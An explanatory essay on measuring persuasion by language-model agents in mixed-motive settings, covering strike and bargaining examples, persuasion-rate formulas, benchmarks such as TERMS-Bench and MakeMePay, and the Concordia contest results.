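# Why language-model agents struggle to persuade others when interests partly conflict, and how persuasion is measured

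## What persuasion is when interests partly conflict

A persuader sends a message hoping to change the recipient's decision, and persuasion occurs when the recipient decides differently than they would have without the message. Researchers in marketing, political science and economics have tried to measure persuasion by watching how people shop, vote, give or invest after someone has tried to sway them. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009) surveys that work, which goes back at least to a 1912 tally of replies to classified advertisements.

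The persuader, the recipient or both may now be a language-model agent. An agent is a large language model (a program that produces text, such as Claude or GPT) together with code, called a scaffold, that gives it memory, instructions and a way to act. The scaffold turns what the agent has observed into a prompt, and the model's reply becomes the agent's next remark or move. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let agents of this kind trade the belongings of 69 of its employees, with no human involvement between the first listing and the final agreement. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals, worth a little over $4,000 in all.

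A buyer and a seller both want a deal but prefer different prices, so their interests partly conflict. Several studies have found that language-model agents are bad at persuading others in such situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which agents scored lower in the scenarios that the designers had expected to require persuasion. Other studies have found agents that persuade well. To compare these findings, it helps to define the situations precisely and to distinguish persuasion from other things that can make someone agree.

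### Mixed motives

In a mixed-motive setting, the parties can gain together, but each is also tempted to gain at the others' expense. The term comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who used it to describe a player's relation to the other player, one "of partnership and competition", rather than a player's uncertainty about what they want (quoted in McKee et al., 2020, *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*).

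*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) classifies settings by their rewards. A setting is cooperative if all parties always receive the same reward. It is adversarial if their rewards always sum to zero, so that whatever one party wins the others lose. In mixed-motive settings, rewards are neither fully aligned nor strictly opposed. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, place these games in the "broad middle" and note that the overwhelming majority of even the simplest two-player games involve some common interest. Machine-learning researchers nevertheless spent much of their effort on two-player zero-sum games, partly because they are easier to solve.

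A small change in incentives can make interests partly conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of a footballer whose team wants to win. Teammates can trust this player to pass whenever a pass makes a goal more likely. If the club then offers a bonus to whoever scores, the player still wants to win but may prefer to shoot, so teammates have less reason to trust the player's shout of "I've got a better angle, stay wide."

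### Five workers and a strike

Five workers each choose, on a given day, to strike or to work. Working pays 4. If at least three of them strike, the boss gives in and everyone receives 6, including anyone who kept working and so has the 4 as well. The contest that Smith and colleagues describe includes a richer scenario of this kind, with an organiser and a boss who cuts wages, but the bare version is enough to show the difficulty. From the point of view of one worker, the pay looks like this:

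| Others on strike | Her pay if she strikes | Her pay if she works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 or 4 | 6 | 10 |

She does better by striking only if exactly two others strike. If fewer do, the strike fails and she loses a day's wage, and if more do, it succeeds without her. Let *p* be the chance that exactly two others strike. Compared with working, striking gains her 2 in that case and costs her 4 in every other, so her expected gain is 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 4, which is positive only when *p* exceeds two thirds.

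The five have mixed motives. Each prefers a successful strike to none, but would rather work while three others strike. Together they earn 20 if nobody strikes, 30 if all five strike, and 38 if exactly three strike, because the two who work then collect 10 each.

Suppose an organiser, human or agent, writes to this worker: "If three of us strike, every one of us ends up better off than today." The message is true and she agrees with it, but she goes to work anyway because she thinks her colleagues are timid and *p* is small. A better argument about the benefits of a successful strike wouldn't help, because she already accepts those benefits and her doubt is about what the other four will do.

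Telling her how keen the others are won't make striking worth her while if she thinks each colleague will strike with the same probability *q*, independently of the rest. There are six ways to pick two strikers out of four colleagues, so *p* = 6*q*²(1 − *q*)². At *q* = 0.2, *p* is about 0.15 and she loses about 3.1 on average by striking. If a message raises *q* to 0.8, *p* and her average loss are the same as before, because she now thinks the strike can succeed without her, whereas earlier she feared it would fail. Even at *q* = 0.5, where *p* is highest, it is only 0.375, far below the two thirds needed.

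A truthful message about support for a cause can make some recipients less likely to participate. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked more than 1,200 students in Hong Kong how many of their classmates would join an annual pro-democracy march. The day before the march, they told a random subset the true share of classmates who planned to go. Students who had guessed too low raised their estimates of turnout and became less likely to march, while those who had guessed too high lowered their estimates and became more likely to march. Cantoni and colleagues think this effect is most likely in long-running movements under partly democratic governments, and suspect that in a single decisive protest large numbers would draw in more people.

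A different message does work in the strike: the organiser can name three workers to strike and tell the other two to keep working. If the named workers believe the plan, each puts *p* close to 1 and prefers to strike, while the other two prefer to work. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, analysed the general game, in which a good is provided only if enough people each make a fixed contribution. They found that having exactly the efficient number of contributors is an equilibrium, meaning that no single person gains by switching. But all five working is also an equilibrium, and the workers start there.

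People seem to reach the better outcome when they can talk. van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983), in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, ran this sort of game with small groups and real money. Groups that could communicate agreed on exactly how many contributors they needed and who those would be, and they obtained the good every time. Groups that could not communicate failed to obtain it 35 percent of the time, and slightly over half of the successful ones contributed more than necessary. Van de Kragt and colleagues propose that communication helped because each named member knew that the result depended on them and that the other named members were in the same position.

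The plan is fragile, though. If the named worker thinks her four colleagues will each keep to their part independently and with the same probability, that probability has to be at least about 0.89 before she should strike. Three workers also have to agree to earn 6 while the other two earn 10. Knowing the arithmetic isn't enough to get that agreement, which takes persuasion in the full sense.

All this assumes that the worker cares only about her own pay. If her strike is decisive, each of her four colleagues also gains 6. If she values a colleague's gain at a quarter of her own, the value of being decisive doubles from 6 to 12. Then *p* only has to exceed one third, so the 50–50 guess about her colleagues, which was too low before, is now enough. A message can therefore work by changing what she expects, as a list of signatures might, or what she cares about, as an appeal to solidarity might.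 This is roughly the distinction DellaVigna and Gentzkow draw between belief-based and preference-based models of persuasion. An organiser who cannot tell which kind of message this worker needs may well choose the wrong one.

### What else produces a yes

When a recipient does what the persuader wanted, persuasion is only one candidate for the cause.

Bargaining power can also get someone a good price without persuasion. A party has it when they can walk away from the talks without losing much, or when the other side cannot. In Project Deal, one agent running on the stronger model Claude Opus 4.5 offered a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. In a parallel run, an agent on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 asked $40 for the same stone and came down to $35. A seller with several bidders hardly has to persuade any of them. Starting prices can also affect the final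 price. Some employees had told their agents to bargain aggressively, and the items those agents sold went for about $6 more. But these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and once Anthropic allowed for that, the aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Asking prices are not entirely separate from persuasion, because a high one may lead a buyer to think the item is worth more. Still, a good price by itself is weak evidence that an agent persuaded anyone.

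Payment and threats change the recipient's situation, whereas persuasion changes only how the recipient sees it or feels about it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow exclude monetary incentives and coercion from their definition for this reason. Suppose the strike organiser has a fund that pays each striker an amount *s*. Striking now beats working when 6*p* + *s* exceeds 4. With *s* = 1 the worker needs *p* above one half, and with *s* above 4 she strikes whatever she thinks of her colleagues. A fine of the same size on anyone who works has the same effect on her choice. The organiser must tell her about the fund or the fine, but her choice changes because her payoffs have changed. A bluff is harder to classify. If she believes in a fund that doesn't exist, only her beliefs have changed, so the bluff is persuasion under the definition used here, though it is dishonest.

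Two friends who want to spend the evening together and do not mind where only need to coordinate. One texts the name of a pub and both turn up. Strictly speaking, the text changed where the other friend went, but that friend had no reason to resist or to suspect the sender, and a habit or a coin toss would have worked as well. This success is little evidence of whether the sender could persuade someone with something to lose. Naming the three strikers is also partly a coordination problem, but it requires persuasion when a worker would rather someone else were on the list.

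A message can also appear to persuade someone who was already willing to act. Suppose two of the worker's colleagues have sworn to her that they will strike, and she knows the other two never will. She has already decided to strike when the organiser's message arrives that evening. She strikes the next morning, and an observer who sees only the message and the strike will credit the organiser with a success. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, rule out such "preaching to the converted" by looking only at people who would not have acted without the message. One can also start with the people who acted after hearing the message and ask how many of them would not have acted without it, as *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) does.

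When agents recruit people in public, it can be hard to tell whether they have persuaded anyone. AI Village is a project in which agents with their own computers and a shared chat pursue open-ended goals. In 2025, four of them set out to gather 100 people in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written, and 23 came, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. Nobody knows how many of the 23 needed persuading and how many were already curious and only needed the time and place. A second event, in June 2026, drew more than 70 acceptances but 15 guests, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), a summary written by a language model that carries a warning about possible errors. The invitations to that event look much more successful when measured by acceptances than by attendance.

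### Agents that act for someone

These distinctions matter when an agent negotiates or organises for someone, because that person usually sees only the result. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model got measurably worse terms, yet they rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even-handed, against 4.05 for deals by the stronger model. It is also hard to tell from a poor result what caused it. In a sequel, agents traded books for employees after a five-minute chat about what each person liked to read. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) attributes the market's shortfall mostly to what the agents did not know about the people they represented, and less to how they traded. Making the agents more persuasive would not have fixed the main problem. Similarly, better speeches from a union's agent would not help much if members are mainly worried about what other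 members will do.

Researchers explain agents' failures to persuade in several ways, which the strike can illustrate. The simplest explanation is that the agent lacks skill, and a better persuader would have found the words or the plan that moved these workers. Another is that agents get their results by choosing good moves and good allies, while their talk adds little. A third is that the recipient's existing beliefs and dispositions determine the outcome almost regardless of the message. The workers may also be right to discount an organiser who wants the strike for reasons of its own, in which case even a perfect speaker would struggle. A final view, which conflicts with the others, is that agents already persuade well, and that the failures are limited to particular tests or to older and weaker models.

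## How persuasion is scored

To judge whether an organiser's message persuaded a worker, one has to compare what she did after receiving it with what she would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Measures of persuasion differ mostly in how they estimate what she would have done. Several make no such estimate and record only how the conversation ended.

| Measure | What it needs | What else can raise it |
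|---|---|---|
| Final payoff, or share of the gains from a deal | The terms reached, and what each side could have accepted | Good pricing, planning, bargaining power |
| Deal rate | A yes or no at the end | Recipients who wanted a deal anyway |
| Amount transferred | A record of every sum promised | Generous recipients |
| Elo rating | Many games among a pool of players | Anything that wins games, including skill at refusing |
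| Comparison with a group that got no message | Two groups alike except for the message | Extra time or attention that came with the message |
| Change from a prior intention | The intention and the later act | Second thoughts |
| Change in a stated belief | The same question asked before and after | Random or obliging answers |
| Rating by a judge model | A transcript | Text that pleases the judge but not the recipient |

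### Payoffs and deals

The simplest way to score persuasion is to measure how good an outcome the persuader got. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2024) had several agents negotiate over several issues at once and scored them on the result. They expected agents to need arithmetic, inference, exploration and planning to reach agreement, so an agent may score low for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as miscalculating how much a deal is worth to it. Smith and colleagues also started from payoffs in the Concordia contest, then examined which scenario tags (labels for the abilities a scenario should require) were associated with low payoffs.

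A deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. It doesn't show how many would have ended in agreement without the agent's attempts to persuade. An advertiser who counted replies in 1912 had the same problem. A code in each advertisement identified which one a customer was answering, but, as DellaVigna and Gentzkow point out, nobody observed how many customers would have replied without the advertisement.

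Differences in acceptance rates between kinds of message don't by themselves show that one kind is more persuasive. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent that plays economic games in words, and counts a success whenever a buyer buys or the other side accepts an offer. Across 9,337 sales messages, the share of buyers who bought varied with the main moral value the message appealed to, such as care, by far more than chance would explain. Across 7,558 offers in a negotiation game, the variation could plausibly have been chance. An algorithm adjusted its choice of appeals as the games went on, so different appeals may have been used in different circumstances, and the paper therefore treats the pattern as a correlation.

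An agent can also reach a deal on bad terms. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $60 and a buyer will pay no more than $100. The $40 between those limits is called the surplus, and a buyer who settles at $70 gets three quarters of it. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test built around the surplus. Each of 13 agents bargained over a single price in 1,800 episodes against a simulator with a hidden price limit, degree of urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The simulator followed the same formulas against every agent, whereas in most such tests the other side is also a language model, so a poor result may be due to either of them.

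Zhang and colleagues' main score is the agent's average share of the surplus over all episodes in which a deal was possible, with a zero wherever the talks failed. It equals the deal rate multiplied by the average share in the deals that the agent did make:

| Bargainer | Possible deals closed | Share of surplus when it closed | Share of surplus overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
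| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

The fixed rule is a short program that moves 30 percent of the remaining distance to its own limit with each new offer. It ties for first place on deal rate.

In a third of the episodes, no price suits both sides, so agreeing is a mistake. Zhang and colleagues count those agreements separately. They also record how well an agent guesses the other side's hidden traits and how often it breaks the rules, for instance by accepting a price beyond its own limit. Because they know the simulator's formulas, they can calculate how well an ideal bargainer would do against the simulator. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 76 percent of the ideal bargainer's performance.

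To explain the remaining gap, the researchers first gave agents the best estimate of the hidden traits that the evidence so far allowed, then revealed the traits themselves. If the estimate helps, the agent had been misinterpreting the evidence. If only the true traits help, the evidence was insufficient. If neither helps, the agent cannot act on what it knows. Revealing the true traits left 98 percent of the gap for GPT-4o-mini but closed most of it for Grok 4.20.

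The share of the surplus an agent wins is a much better measure of bargaining than a deal rate, but it doesn't test persuasion by argument. The simulator's formulas for accepting, walking away and making counter-offers use the prices, the round and the simulator's own hidden traits, but not the agent's words. The agents' overall shares still differed by a factor of 3.7. So a large share in some other negotiation, where words might matter, is not by itself evidence that they did.

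### Money handed over, and Elo ratings

Some tests score persuasion by how much the recipient concedes. In *AREG*, Sakhawat and Sadab (2026) devised a game in which one agent tries to get money from another, and scored persuasion and resistance separately. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) then had fifteen agents play 1,049 games against one another, in both roles. The persuader (their "requester") asks for money for a cause. The recipient (their "holder") has $100 and is told to keep as much as possible, but may give if that seems reasonable. The score is the share of the $100 that the recipient gives. The game is zero-sum in money, so the two sides' interests overlap less than the five workers' do.

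The amount transferred is a finer measure than a yes-or-no result, but its average can mislead. Recipients gave away about a fifth of their money on average, yet they gave nothing in 47 percent of games and everything in 11 percent. The average also includes money that recipients would have given to anyone. A recipient who gives every persuader $20, however weak the request, adds $20 to each persuader's score. Sadab and colleagues had every persuader face every recipient, which made the scores comparable and let them estimate how much of the outcome depended on each side. This design doesn't show how much recipients would have given without a request.

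A persuasion score also depends on the recipient's instructions. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) uses a similar game, MakeMePay, in which a "con-artist" model tries to get money from a "mark" with $100, and the score is the mean donation. Some marks got no instructions on how to revise their beliefs, while others were told to follow one of four models of belief updating, including one in which wishes distort the evidence. The mean donation therefore measures how well a persuader does with a particular kind of recipient.

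Elo ratings, which come from chess, summarise many games between players of different strength. Before a game, the formula turns the difference between a player's rating *R* and the opponent's rating *Q* into an expected score *E*. Afterwards it adjusts the player's rating according to the actual score *S*, which is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Q* − *R*)/400))

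new rating = *R* + *K*(*S* − *E*)

The constant *K* sets how far one game can move a rating. A player rated 1600 who meets one rated 1400 has an expected score of about 0.76. With *K* = 32, a win adds about 8 points to the higher-rated player's rating and a loss subtracts about 24.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 39 models at bargaining in this way. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 994.5, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 810.8. On the usual 400-point scale, that gap would give Gemini an expected score of about 0.74 against Claude. GPT-6 Astra (693.0) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (690.2) are too close to separate, given the margins of error. The ratings are relative to this pool of players, so they aren't comparable with ratings from another contest.

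A rating also doesn't show how a player won. In the game that Sadab and colleagues ran, the recipient won 873 times and the persuader 149 times, with 27 draws at exactly $50. An agent that plays both roles equally often, refuses every request as recipient and raises nothing as persuader would win half its games. A single rating for both roles would put it near the middle of the table, although it has never persuaded anyone. Sadab and colleagues avoid this by keeping a separate rating for each role, and they use the ratings only to sort and summarise results. Elo ratings also don't reflect the size of a win if the winner is whichever side ends up with more money, so raising $51 counts the same as raising $100.

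### Leaving some people alone

A researcher can measure a message's effect by sending it to randomly chosen members of a group and comparing them with the rest. The share of non-recipients who act is the baseline rate, which directly estimates what recipients would have done without the message. The lift is the share of recipients who act minus the baseline rate.

Economists often go one step further and divide by the share of people whom there was still something to persuade of. The persuasion rate that DellaVigna and Gentzkow use, which DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced in 2007, is

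*f* = 100 × (*y*ₜ − *y*꜀) / (*e*ₜ − *e*꜀) × 1 / (1 − *y*₀)

Here *y*ₜ and *y*꜀ are the shares of the treatment and control groups who act, and *e*ₜ and *e*꜀ are the shares of each group whom the message reached. *y*₀ is the share who would act without the message, which researchers usually estimate from the control group. In a 1926 experiment, Harold Gosnell sent 3,000 voters a card reminding them to register and sent no card to another 2,700. Registration was 42 percent with the card and 33 percent without. If everyone who was sent the card read it, the persuasion rate is 9/67, or 13.4 percent.

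Adjusting for exposure can greatly change the measured effect of a message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10 percent of the group received it, and 80 percent of people were going to vote anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50 percent.

Now take two games in which an agent asks people to join a collective effort, and suppose that everyone in the treatment group reads the appeal. Each game has 100 recipients who get the appeal and a matching 100 who don't. With groups this small, chance alone could produce some of these differences, so treat the figures as exact:

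| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Join unasked | 40 | 5 |
| Join after the appeal | 55 | 25 |
| Raw success | 55% | 25% |
| Lift | 15 points | 20 points |
| Persuasion rate | 15/60 = 25% | 20/95 = about 21% |
| Joiners who needed the appeal | 15/55 = about 27% | 20/25 = 80% |

The agent in game A looks better on raw success and the persuasion rate, while the agent in game B looks better on lift and the share of joiners who would otherwise have stayed out. All four figures are correct, but they answer different questions. Lift is the right measure for an organiser who needs as many extra people as possible. The persuasion rate measures how often an unwilling person gives way, and the share in the last row measures how much credit an agent deserves for the turnout. None of them measures the agent's skill alone, because the 60 unwilling people in game A may have been closer to joining than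 the 95 in game B. A fair comparison would require sending both agents to the same kind of recipient.

Such reversals occur with real data. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a clothing retailer that sent some customers 17 catalogues instead of 12 over eight months. Purchases rose by 14 percent among people who had seldom bought before and by 5 percent among frequent buyers. But the persuasion rate, calculated from the share of customers who bought anything at all, was higher for the frequent buyers, at 7.0 percent compared with 4.3 percent for the others.

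The persuasion rate assumes that no one does the opposite of what the message asks, which is doubtful in some mixed-motive settings. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* makes this assumption and divides recipients into those already persuaded, those who can't be persuaded and those the message would move. Suppose the appeal in game A puts off 10 of the 40 who were willing and wins over 25 of the 60 who weren't. The total is still 55, so the formula still gives 25 percent, although the appeal moved 25/60, or about 42 percent, of the unwilling. In general, when some people react against the message, the formula gives a lower bound on the share of the unwilling it persuaded. The Hong Kong march experiment shows that such backlash can happen.

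The formula has a different problem when the message reaches only part of the group. It divides by the unwilling share of the whole group, but the people reached may be more or less willing than the rest. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the measure, as commonly used, generally does not give the true rate of persuasion for any group of people. It does give the true rate when people are assigned at random, everyone assigned the message receives it, and the message puts off no one who was already willing, as in the two games. Even then, the rate becomes erratic when nearly everyone is already willing. If 95 people in 100 would join unasked, only five are left to persuade, so one extra joiner moves the rate by 20 points.

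Comparing against a control group can also require many people. DellaVigna and Gentzkow discuss an online advertising experiment with more than 1.5 million users, in which only 64 percent of the treatment group saw the advertisements. The treatment group bought 3 percent more than the control group, but chance could explain the difference.

### Before and after

A researcher can also measure persuasion without a comparison group, by asking recipients what they intend to do before the persuader speaks and checking what they do afterward. Research on the board game Diplomacy uses this approach, comparing the moves players had planned with the moves they made. It shows which people changed course, which a comparison of group averages cannot do. But it assumes that without the message, people would have done what they first intended. They may change their minds for other reasons, such as thinking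 longer, talking to a friend, noticing a mistake, or taking a second question as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

Suppose 30 of 100 people say they will join, then hear an appeal, and 45 join. The appeal seems to have won over 15 of the 70 who had not said yes, a persuasion rate of about 21 percent. In another group of 100, 30 say they will join and 42 do so without hearing an appeal. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the second group's increase of 12 from the first group's 15, which leaves 3 people won over by the appeal. The persuasion rate is then 3 of the 58 who would not have joined without it, or about 5 percent. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the appeal. Counting every change as persuasion causes a larger error when a study includes only people who said no at first, because they can only change to yes.

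*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman et al., 2026) used both kinds of comparison in an experiment with 1,283 people. Groups of up to five played five rounds of a game about preventing a flood. In each round, every player had 10 tokens and chose how many to contribute. If the group contributed an average of at least six tokens per player, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was an 80 percent chance that they all lost everything for that round. The researchers assigned whole groups at random. In the control groups, players chose once per round. In the other groups, they made a first choice, read a short message or chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and then confirmed or revised their choice.

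The experiment allows two measures of persuasion, which are the difference in final contributions between the AI groups and the control groups, and how far each player moved between the first choice and the last. But the control groups were never asked to reconsider, so neither measure separates the effect of what the assistant said from the effect of a second chance to think. Players who know they can revise a choice may also take less care over the first one. Comparing the AI groups with the groups that read a short message partly solves this problem, because both had a second chance, although the amount of time and attention could still differ. The first round gives the cleanest comparison, because from the second round on, players have seen whether their group succeeded, and differences between conditions partly reflect how earlier rounds went.

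### Answers and ratings

Many tests of agents record what the recipient says it believes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had language models try to talk one another out of their answers, using multiple-choice exam questions and 1,000 debatable claims. The recipient first answers alone. The persuader then argues for a different answer, and the recipient answers again. Zhao and colleagues sort the results into three shares, which add up to one:

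- The adoption rate, which they call the persuasion rate, is the share of cases in which the recipient takes up the answer that the persuader argued for.
- The resistance rate, their "remain rate", is the share in which the recipient keeps its first answer.
- The "other rate" covers recipients that switch to some third answer or give no valid one.

On the exam questions, the adoption rate includes only cases in which the recipient was right at first, so adopting the persuader's answer means accepting an error. On the debatable claims, a model that starts out supporting or opposing a claim only has to become neutral to count as persuaded, while one that starts neutral has to take the side the persuader was given. A high adoption rate on these claims therefore doesn't necessarily mean that any model reversed its position.

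Unlike the economists' persuasion rate, this measure of the same name doesn't subtract recipients who would have switched anyway. It needs no correction for recipients who already agreed, because all of them start out disagreeing with the persuader. The missing subtraction would be unusually easy to make here, because researchers can ask a language model the same question afresh, as Zhao and colleagues did, whereas a person would remember answering it. Zhao and colleagues sampled the answers with some randomness, so a model that got a question right by luck the first time might get it wrong the next time without a persuader. Asking the question twice without any persuasion would show how often that happens.

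A recipient can also switch answers for reasons that have little to do with the persuader's argument. In one pair of models, the recipient adopted the wrong answer 46.3 percent of the time when it saw only the persuader's message, and 65.8 percent when it also saw the persuader's reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length gave 62.3 percent, and repeatedly stating the conclusion gave 70.9 percent. All of these switches count as persuasion under the definition used here, because the text changed the answer, but they would be poor evidence that the persuader argues well.

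To catch smaller shifts, Zhao and colleagues also asked recipients to rate their agreement from 1 to 5, following *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), which scores models both as persuaders and as recipients. If the persuader's target is 5, the score for a rise is the change divided by the distance from the starting rating to 5. The score for a fall is negative, and is the change divided by the distance to 1. A move from 2 to 4 scores 2/3, and a move from 2 to 1 scores −1. A move from 4 to 5 scores 1, though it is half as big as the move from 2 to 4. The average score therefore depends on where recipients start as well as how far they move.

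Zhao and colleagues note that a changed answer is not the same as a lasting change of belief. In a mixed-motive setting, people may also change their answer without changing what they do, as when the worker who agreed with the organiser still went to work.

The remaining measures depend on a judge model, a language model that reads the conversation. In some tests the judge only records outcomes. Sadab and colleagues had one read each reply from a recipient and record any sum promised, and they checked a sample against human readings. The score is still the amount promised, provided that the judge reads the replies correctly. In other tests the judge rates how persuasive a message is, which is easier to run because it needs no recipient. Such a rating is a prediction about how people or agents would respond, so researchers have to check it against how they do respond. A judge might well rate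 a stirring speech about solidarity above a dry note naming the three workers who should strike, though the note may be what persuades them.

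## The view that agents lack persuasive skill

On one view, most failures of language-model agents to persuade come from a lack of skill. The agents don't work out what would move the recipients, or they work it out but don't act on it. For example, an agent organising a strike might write a stirring speech about solidarity when a short note naming three strikers would have worked.

Evidence for this view has to come from situations where persuasion could succeed and from agents that differ in little but skill. The 2024 Concordia contest comes closest to meeting these conditions. The Cooperative AI Foundation ran it with Google DeepMind and several universities for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *Cooperative AI Contest*, the foundation's announcement for entrants, defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to reach one's own goals in ways that also promote social welfare,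 across many settings and partners. Twenty-five teams entered agents that all ran on the same language model. Smith and colleagues, many of whom organised the contest, found that persuasion was among the things these agents struggled with most.

### The simulator and its five dilemmas

Concordia is open-source software for acting out social situations in text. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, compare it to a tabletop role-playing game, where players say what their characters try to do and a storyteller, the game master, tells them what happens. In Concordia, a language model and some code do the game master's job. A scenario runs in small steps:

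1. The game master describes to each agent what its character can see and hear.
2. The agent replies in ordinary prose with one thing that its character says or tries to do.
3. The game master works out the result, updates its record of the situation, and describes what happened to the characters who would notice.

Designers choose how much freedom to give the game master. It can invent events, or code can hold it to fixed rules.

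The agents are built from components, pieces of code that often prompt the language model with a question, such as "What kind of person am I?", and pass on the answer. A single acting component uses the other components' outputs to determine the character's next move. By changing the questions, a contestant can change how an agent arrives at what it says without changing the underlying language model.

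The contest's scenarios came from five families. Before it began, the designers gave each family its scenario tags:

| Family | Situation | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Pub coordination | Friends want to go out together but prefer different pubs, and a pub may turn out to be closed | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices for several rounds | Negotiation, calculation |
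| Labour collective action | Workers decide each day whether to strike, with an organiser urging them on and a boss cutting wages | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| State formation | The elders of two villages under threat from raiders negotiate an alliance and must keep influential villagers on side | Negotiation, persuasion |
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then choose in small games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it | Persuasion, calculation, convention following, discouraging antisocial behaviour |

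The persuasion tag marks scenarios in which an agent has to "convince others through reasoned dialogue". A separate negotiation tag marks scenarios in which an agent has to communicate to get the best outcome it can for itself.

Most of the scenarios reward a focal agent, the one being tested, only if it finds and uses opportunities for mutual gain. This matters for the skill view because a low score then means the agent missed an available gain. The designers made some exceptions in the final test, adding uncooperative co-players to see whether agents would let themselves be exploited.

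Each scenario ran in one of two modes. In visitor mode, the focal agent was outnumbered by characters running strategies that the organisers wrote, such as naive altruism, stubbornness, or cooperating only if others do. This tested whether the agent could read and adapt to a group with its own habits. In resident mode, copies of the focal agent outnumbered the characters running the organisers' strategy. This tested whether cooperation among the copies was stable, and whether it survived when someone who didn't cooperate joined them.

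A persuader's task differs greatly between the two modes. The strike described earlier needs three of five workers to stay out, so a visitor has to persuade at least two strangers. In resident mode, three or four of the workers run the same code, so a scaffold that tends to strike could succeed with hardly any argument, while a suspicious one would have to overcome its own suspicion in every colleague.

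### Twenty-five scaffolds on one model

Smith and colleagues write an agent's behaviour as LLM(*f*(*o*)), where *o* is what the agent has observed, *f* is the scaffold, and LLM is the language model. Contestants submitted only *f*, and every team used Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The organisers capped the number of calls an agent could make to the model per step and barred outside help during the test. They wanted to keep rich teams from buying a better model. Because all the agents used the same model, a difference between two agents' scores can't come from one having a better model.

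The organisers chose Gemma 2 because it performed best for its price among the models they tried. The contest is therefore evidence about what a small model could do with scaffolds in 2024, not about the most capable models, even of that year.

Between September and November 2024, teams could submit an agent once a day and see how it scored on a public set of scenarios. The 197 participants made 878 submissions. The organisers then tested the final agents on 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. These came from the same five families, but the time, place and number of players varied, and each character had its own memories, personality and social position. Teams could not write a script for a particular pub or timid worker, so an agent had to work out from the conversation what situation it was in and whom it was dealing with.

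### How Smith and colleagues inferred a weakness in persuasion

Smith and colleagues inferred persuasive ability from the pattern of scores. The contest has no baseline rate, and the organisers did not compare co-players' intentions with their later actions.

They began with the tags. The designers had fixed these before the competition, so nobody could choose which scenarios counted as persuasion after seeing where the agents had failed.

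Next they put the scores on a common scale. In each scenario, a judge model read the outcomes that the game master had generated and gave each agent a number. Those numbers meant different things in different scenarios, so the researchers rescaled them:

rescaled score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The average agent scored 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005, which Smith and colleagues take to leave considerable room for progress. But a score near 0.4 need not mean two fifths of the way to good cooperation, as the bare strike game shows. Payoffs in that game range from 0 to 10. A worker who says nothing and goes to work while nobody strikes earns 4, which would be a rescaled score of 0.4. If all five workers strike, each scores only 0.6. To score 1, a worker has to stay at work while at least three others strike. The contest's scenarios had their own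 payoffs, so these figures don't carry over to them.

Differences between scenarios tell us more. In one scenario the average score came close to 0.9, and in several others it was above half of what was theoretically possible, but in most it was lower. To find out which tags went with low scores, Smith and colleagues fitted a hierarchical beta regression. The beta distribution is a standard way to describe quantities that lie between 0 and 1. For a given agent, the model looks roughly like this:

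log(*m* / (1 − *m*)) = *a* + the sum over all tags of (*b* + *u*)*x*

Here *m* is the agent's expected score in a scenario, and *a* sets the baseline for a scenario without tags. For each tag, *x* is 1 if the scenario has the tag and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the tag's effect on the average agent, and *u* is how far this agent departs from that average. The model is hierarchical because it estimates a separate effect for each agent but pulls it towards the average *b*, so that a few odd games don't make one agent look like a uniquely bad persuader. It also allows the effects of different tags to be correlated, since an agent that is bad at persuading may well be bad at negotiating too.

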